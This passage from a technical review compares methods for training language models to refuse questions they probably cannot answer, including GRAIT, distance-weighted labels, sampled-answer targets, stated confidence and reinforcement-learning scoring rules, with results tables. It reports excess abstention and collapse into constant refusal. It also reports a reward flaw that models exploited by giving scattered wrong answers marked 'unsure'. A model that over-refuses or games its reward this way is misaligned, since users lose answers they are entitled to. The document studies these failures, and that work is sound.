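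It is less clear that the gradients cause the improvement, because GRAIT also selects the known examples with the highest accuracy. A separate experiment changed only how the known examples were selected.

| Known examples | Right | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 36.4 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Lowest accuracy | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 |

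When the known examples were chosen at random, the score was no better than with plain labels, even though the method still used gradients to choose and weight the unknown examples. The version without gradient selection builds its dataset as R-Tuning does, so it may also have used random known examples. If so, the choice of known examples could explain the whole gain.

The counts support the same conclusion. For the same model, the CRaFT paper found 5,175 MMLU questions that it answered with accuracy below 0.5. If GRAIT's split was similar, its 4,000 unknown examples were more than three quarters of those available, while its 1,000 known examples were the top ninth of the known ones. A run with the most accurate known examples and randomly chosen unknown ones would settle the question.

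This experiment is also direct evidence about borderline questions, since the known examples with the lowest accuracy are just above the threshold. Training on them produced the most right answers and the most wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these examples resemble unknown questions but have opposite targets, which makes refusal harder to learn. The extra right answers fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on questions a model sometimes gets right helps it answer more of them. Under the scoring rule that awards $p-\tau$ on average, training on the most accurate known examples scored best for any threshold above 0.45.

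On TriviaQA, Llama 3 scored 18.5 with GRAIT, compared with −0.5 with plain labels and 2.0 with CRaFT. All three runs used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights. In the CRaFT paper, which did not use LoRA for both datasets, the same model scored 18.8 on TriviaQA with plain labels and 21.5 with CRaFT. GRAIT may therefore mostly repair a weakness of LoRA training in this setting.

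GRAIT transferred unevenly to new questions. The model trained on MMLU had a THS of 34.3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 12.2 for the model trained on plain labels. But the model trained on TriviaQA scored −4.4 on Natural Questions, worse than random refusal. The original model scored 5.0 when told to say "I don't know". It gave about as many wrong answers as the GRAIT model (38.6% against 38.8%) and more right ones (31.1% against 21.9%).

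### Weighting by distance from the threshold

A simpler weight follows from the cost of a wrong decision, $|p-\tau|$, with the sampled accuracy in place of $p$:

$$w = |\hat p - \tau|.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, a question the model answers correctly ten times out of ten has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.1 for six correct answers and to zero for five.

To see the effect, consider a group of questions that the model processes alike. Cross-entropy training makes it answer the group when the total weight on "known" labels exceeds the total weight on "unknown" ones. The difference between the two totals is

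$$\sum_{\hat p_i \ge \tau}(\hat p_i-\tau) \;-\; \sum_{\hat p_i<\tau}(\tau-\hat p_i) \;=\; \sum_i (\hat p_i - \tau),$$

which is positive exactly when the group's average sampled accuracy is above the threshold. For questions the model cannot tell apart, this is the right rule. Sampled accuracy is also correct on average, however few answers go into it, so sampling noise no longer moves the switch point in one direction.

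Plain labels lack this property. In the earlier group of questions with $p = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$, plain labels moved the switch to just under 0.3. Distance weights move it back to one half, where the group's average accuracy is 0.5.

The same reasoning shows how to train a cautious model without the all-ten rule. With one sampled answer per question, $\hat p$ is either 1 or 0, so a right answer gets weight $1-\tau$ and a wrong one gets weight $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.8, each "unknown" label counts four times as much as a "known" one. Sampling more answers reduces the noise but doesn't change the target policy.

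Distance weights also make better use of the data than an all-or-nothing filter. If all values of $p$ are equally common, 12% of labels based on ten answers are wrong at a threshold of 0.5, but these labels carry only about 4% of the total weight. Only questions with exactly five right answers, about one in eleven, drop out completely, whereas the all-or-nothing filter discards 82% of questions.

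Weighting still fails if a strict grader rejects "Mark Twain" ten times out of ten, because the wrong label then gets the maximum weight. A model that memorises its training set can also learn wrong labels despite their low weights, because a low weight slows the learning of a label but does not change the label. The argument also holds only if the training set keeps the natural mix of questions. GRAIT's mix of four unknown questions for every known one would move the switch point far more than the weights could correct.

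### Training on every sampled answer

Another approach puts the sampled accuracy into the targets. In 2023, Yang and colleagues did this by turning each of ten sampled answers into its own training example. Right answers stay as they are, and a refusal replaces each wrong one. A question the model gets right six times in ten appears six times with a right answer and four times with a refusal.

The loss for such a question is lowest when the model answers with a probability of 0.6, whereas a hard label would push that probability to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the method also treats groups of similar questions much as distance weighting does. With $k$ right answers out of ten, answers outnumber refusals by $k-(10-k) = 20(\hat p - 0.5)$, which is proportional to the distance from the threshold.

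Greedy decoding reintroduces a fixed threshold when the model is in use. The model answers when $p$ is above about one half, or somewhat higher if the right answers vary in wording. Someone who wants a threshold of 0.8 would have to read the probability of refusal directly and apply a different cut-off to it.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with a single threshold on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They also tried two ways of stating confidence, opening the target for a known question with a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident" or "I'm fairly confident". The second test set is a subset of Natural Questions that excludes ambiguous questions. All figures are percentages.

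| Method | TriviaQA: unknown refused | TriviaQA: known refused | TriviaQA: accuracy | Natural Questions: unknown refused | Natural Questions: known refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| Single threshold | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 | 31.0 | 9.8 |
| Confidence as a percentage | 61.1 | 12.4 | 69.8 | 47.3 | 12.2 |
| Confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 13.6 |
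| Every sampled answer | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 |

Training on every answer gave the most correct refusals and the most excess abstention. Compared with using the single threshold, it raised the refusal rate on TriviaQA by 20 percentage points for unknown questions and 6 for known ones. The extra refusals were selective, since random ones would have raised both rates about equally.

Softer targets may not be the only cause of the difference between the two models. The single-threshold model used a threshold of 0.1, so one right answer in ten was enough to label a question "known", and the model learned to answer many questions it usually got wrong. The model trained on every answer had an effective threshold near 0.5. It also saw 80,000 examples in one pass, while the single-threshold model saw 16,000 in two passes. Comparing the models at a threshold of 0.5, with the same number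 of updates for each, would isolate the effect of the targets.

After training on TriviaQA alone, the model trained on every sampled answer refused only 9.5% of the unknown MMLU questions. When Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the training set, the model refused 79.0% of the unknown questions, but it also refused 44.6% of the known ones, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%.

The test labels probably account for part of this. Suppose the model puts 40% of its probability on the correct letter and 20% on each of the others. Greedy decoding picks the correct letter, so the question counts as known in the test, but about six of its ten training targets are refusals. A model with a threshold of 0.5 should refuse this question, but the refusal is scored as excess abstention.

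### Stating a confidence level

The targets with stated confidence allow a cleaner comparison with the single-threshold method, because they use the same 0.1 threshold and number of examples and differ only in how the answers open. When the targets stated confidence in words, the model refused 11 percentage points more of the unknown TriviaQA questions and less than one point more of the known ones.

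Two further tests by Yang and colleagues make it unlikely that this was only a general shift towards refusal, which would have raised refusal rates in both tests. One contained 1,000 questions about who wrote particular scientific papers published in 2023, chosen so that the model could not know the answers. The other contained 1,000 easy questions that the model had written itself and could answer. The single-threshold model refused 34.2% of the first set and 8.0% of the second, while the model trained with confidence as a percentage refused 87.3% and 5.1%.

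The reason the opening phrase helps is uncertain. Graded targets may teach the model which questions are harder, whereas the plain method gives the same target to a fact the model recalls once in ten tries and a fact it always recalls. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra words also give the model more computation before it answers. The advantage over a prompt held for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The paper does not test whether the stated percentages are accurate, so a user can't safely apply a threshold to them.

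In 2026, Moon tried to train newer models to state accurate confidence percentages. The targets came from P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct, adjusted using graded examples. Two of the three trained copies of OLMo 3 7B stated 29% confidence for about 99% of the answers. Stating the same confidence almost every time can be less wrong on average than the original model's near-certainty, but it is useless for deciding which questions to refuse. The same training worked better in a single run on Qwen2.5-7B. That model used 14 different values, and answering only when its stated confidence was above 75% gave an average score of about 0.02 under the scoring rule, slightly better than refusing everything.

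A third way to avoid fixing one label for each question is to put a threshold in the prompt, as in Cheng and colleagues' model with adjustable caution. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 to answer only when its adjusted P(True) was high enough. The model did not learn a general rule, since it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that had not appeared in training.

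Training at four thresholds instead of two removed this reversal. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also scored higher than constant refusal at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it had not seen. But this version had 50% more training examples and only one run, and, like the first version, it stopped refusing when asked for a short reply.

### Scoring attempts instead of labelling questions

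Reinforcement learning scores the model's replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. With Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, questions don't need to be labeled as known or unknown to the model.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where training adjusts $z$. Its expected score is $J = s(p-\tau)$, and the average push on $z$ is the slope

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = s(1-s)(p-\tau).$$

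With $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the push is zero for a question with $p = 0.5$, 0.0125 for one with $p = 0.55$, and 0.1125 for one with $p = 0.95$. Training on a hard label gives a push of 0.5 in one direction or the other in all three cases.

Individual attempts on a borderline question still produce large updates in both directions, but over many attempts these nearly cancel. The model's behaviour on such a question then depends mostly on what it learns from similar ones. The scores also change as the model learns. If it learns a fact during training, its later answers earn points, whereas training on an old "I don't know" label would still penalise them.

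Practical versions of the method can lose this signal. Terven and colleagues sample several replies to a question and compare each reply's score $R_i$ with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the reply more likely. If all $n$ replies are answers, every score ($1-\tau$ or $-\tau$) includes $-\tau$, which the subtraction removes. The comparison still teaches the model which answers are right, but not whether it should have abstained. When a model answers 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight replies contain only answers, and this rises to 92% when it answers 99% of the time.

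Constant refusal is even harder to escape. If every reply in a group is a refusal, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. A model that answers 2% of the time produces such a group 85% of the time. This may partly explain the collapse into constant abstention that Moon cites from Che and colleagues (2026).

### A reward for agreement

An and Xu instead have the model answer every question and then add "sure" or "unsure", and they count "unsure" as abstention. For each question, they sample ten replies and group the answers by meaning. If an answer belongs to a group of at least five, adding "sure" earns a point; otherwise, adding "unsure" does. Correct answers earn a second reward.

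Suppose six replies give the year 1912, three give 1911 and one gives 1915. The six earn the point if they say "sure", and the other four earn it if they say "unsure". A single label for the question would treat all ten alike. But the confidence reward measures agreement, so it would encourage "sure" just as much if 1912 were wrong, and only the accuracy reward would counteract that.

This reward also retains a hard cut-off. If the model gives an answer 40% of the time, then each time that answer appears, there is a 52% chance that at least four of the other nine replies agree with it, so whether "sure" or "unsure" is the better choice is close to random. Training makes only one pass over the questions, so each question gets one draw of ten replies. The noise therefore averages out across similar questions but not across repeated draws for the same question.

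An and Xu trained two models on ParaRel and tested them on other datasets as well. The table shows $F1_{rel}$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods in the two middle rows both use semantic entropy, one to make fixed labels and the other to reward replies.

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Semantic entropy as labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
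| Semantic entropy as a reward | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Reward for each answer | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning was the best of the four methods on the dataset used for training but did badly on the other three datasets. Flipping a coin for each question would score about 46 on TriviaQA and 48 on Natural Questions, so R-Tuning's refusals there were close to worthless by this measure. Both reward methods transferred much better. The pattern was the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

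Switching from labels to rewards seems to matter at least as much as using a finer reward for each answer. On TriviaQA, the reward version of semantic entropy beat the label version by 17.3 points, and the per-answer reward added another 5.8. On Natural Questions, the same two changes added 9.5 and 11.8 points. Part of the second gain may come from the accuracy reward, which teaches the model to answer better as well as to judge its answers.

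The accuracy reward is also essential for preventing constant abstention. When An and Xu removed it, the model marked nearly everything "unsure". It could earn the full reward by giving scattered wrong answers and admitting doubt about each one. This second route to constant abstention comes from a flaw in the reward.

### Rewards that follow the user's threshold

In a study published in October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested the scoring rule itself as the reward. They trained four versions of Qwen3-14B, with three runs each, on 504 TriviaQA questions with 24 replies per question. The table shows two of these versions and methods that leave the answering model unchanged. Scores are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning did not use.

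| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered (%) | Errors among answers (%) | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.279 |
| Trained, fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3 | 31.0 | −0.077 |
| Trained, penalty follows the threshold | +0.009 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −0.023 |
| Original model with filter | +0.024 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.031 |
| Original model with trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −0.012 |
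| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Training greatly improved on the prompted model, but always refusing would have achieved nearly all of that gain. The versions differed in whether the penalty changed with the threshold, how many replies the method compared at once, and whether each question appeared under one threshold or three. Each change raised the average TriviaQA score, but results varied so much between runs that the intervals for all three effects include zero.

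Changing the threshold also had little effect on how often the trained models answered. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by 2.0 percentage points when the training reward depended on the threshold, and by 2.2 when training used a fixed penalty. The selector's share fell from about 41% to 21%. Terven and colleagues point out that the threshold has no effect on the comparison when every reply is an answer, but they don't claim that this caused the weak results. Their training was also short, so a longer run might do better.

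Penalising mistakes at all made a much clearer difference. In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues compared the scoring rule with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On TriviaQA, the scoring rule raised the average score by 0.13 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.34 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.17 for Qwen3-14B. Only Qwen3-14B, the largest model, ended with an average score above zero, at 0.034.

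If the threshold is applied outside the model, the model doesn't have to learn what a number in the prompt means. This still requires graded answers, though perhaps not many. Moon fitted such a filter for OLMo 3 7B on TriviaQA and tested it at a threshold of 0.75. The filter did worse than constant refusal when fitted on 100 graded questions, but better when fitted on 200. However, a filter fitted on one kind of question can fail on another. In a test across several models, filters fitted on TriviaQA did worse than constant refusal at 0.75 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

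Training may still be the better choice when the penalty for mistakes is high. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which a single model responded only weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold at high penalties.
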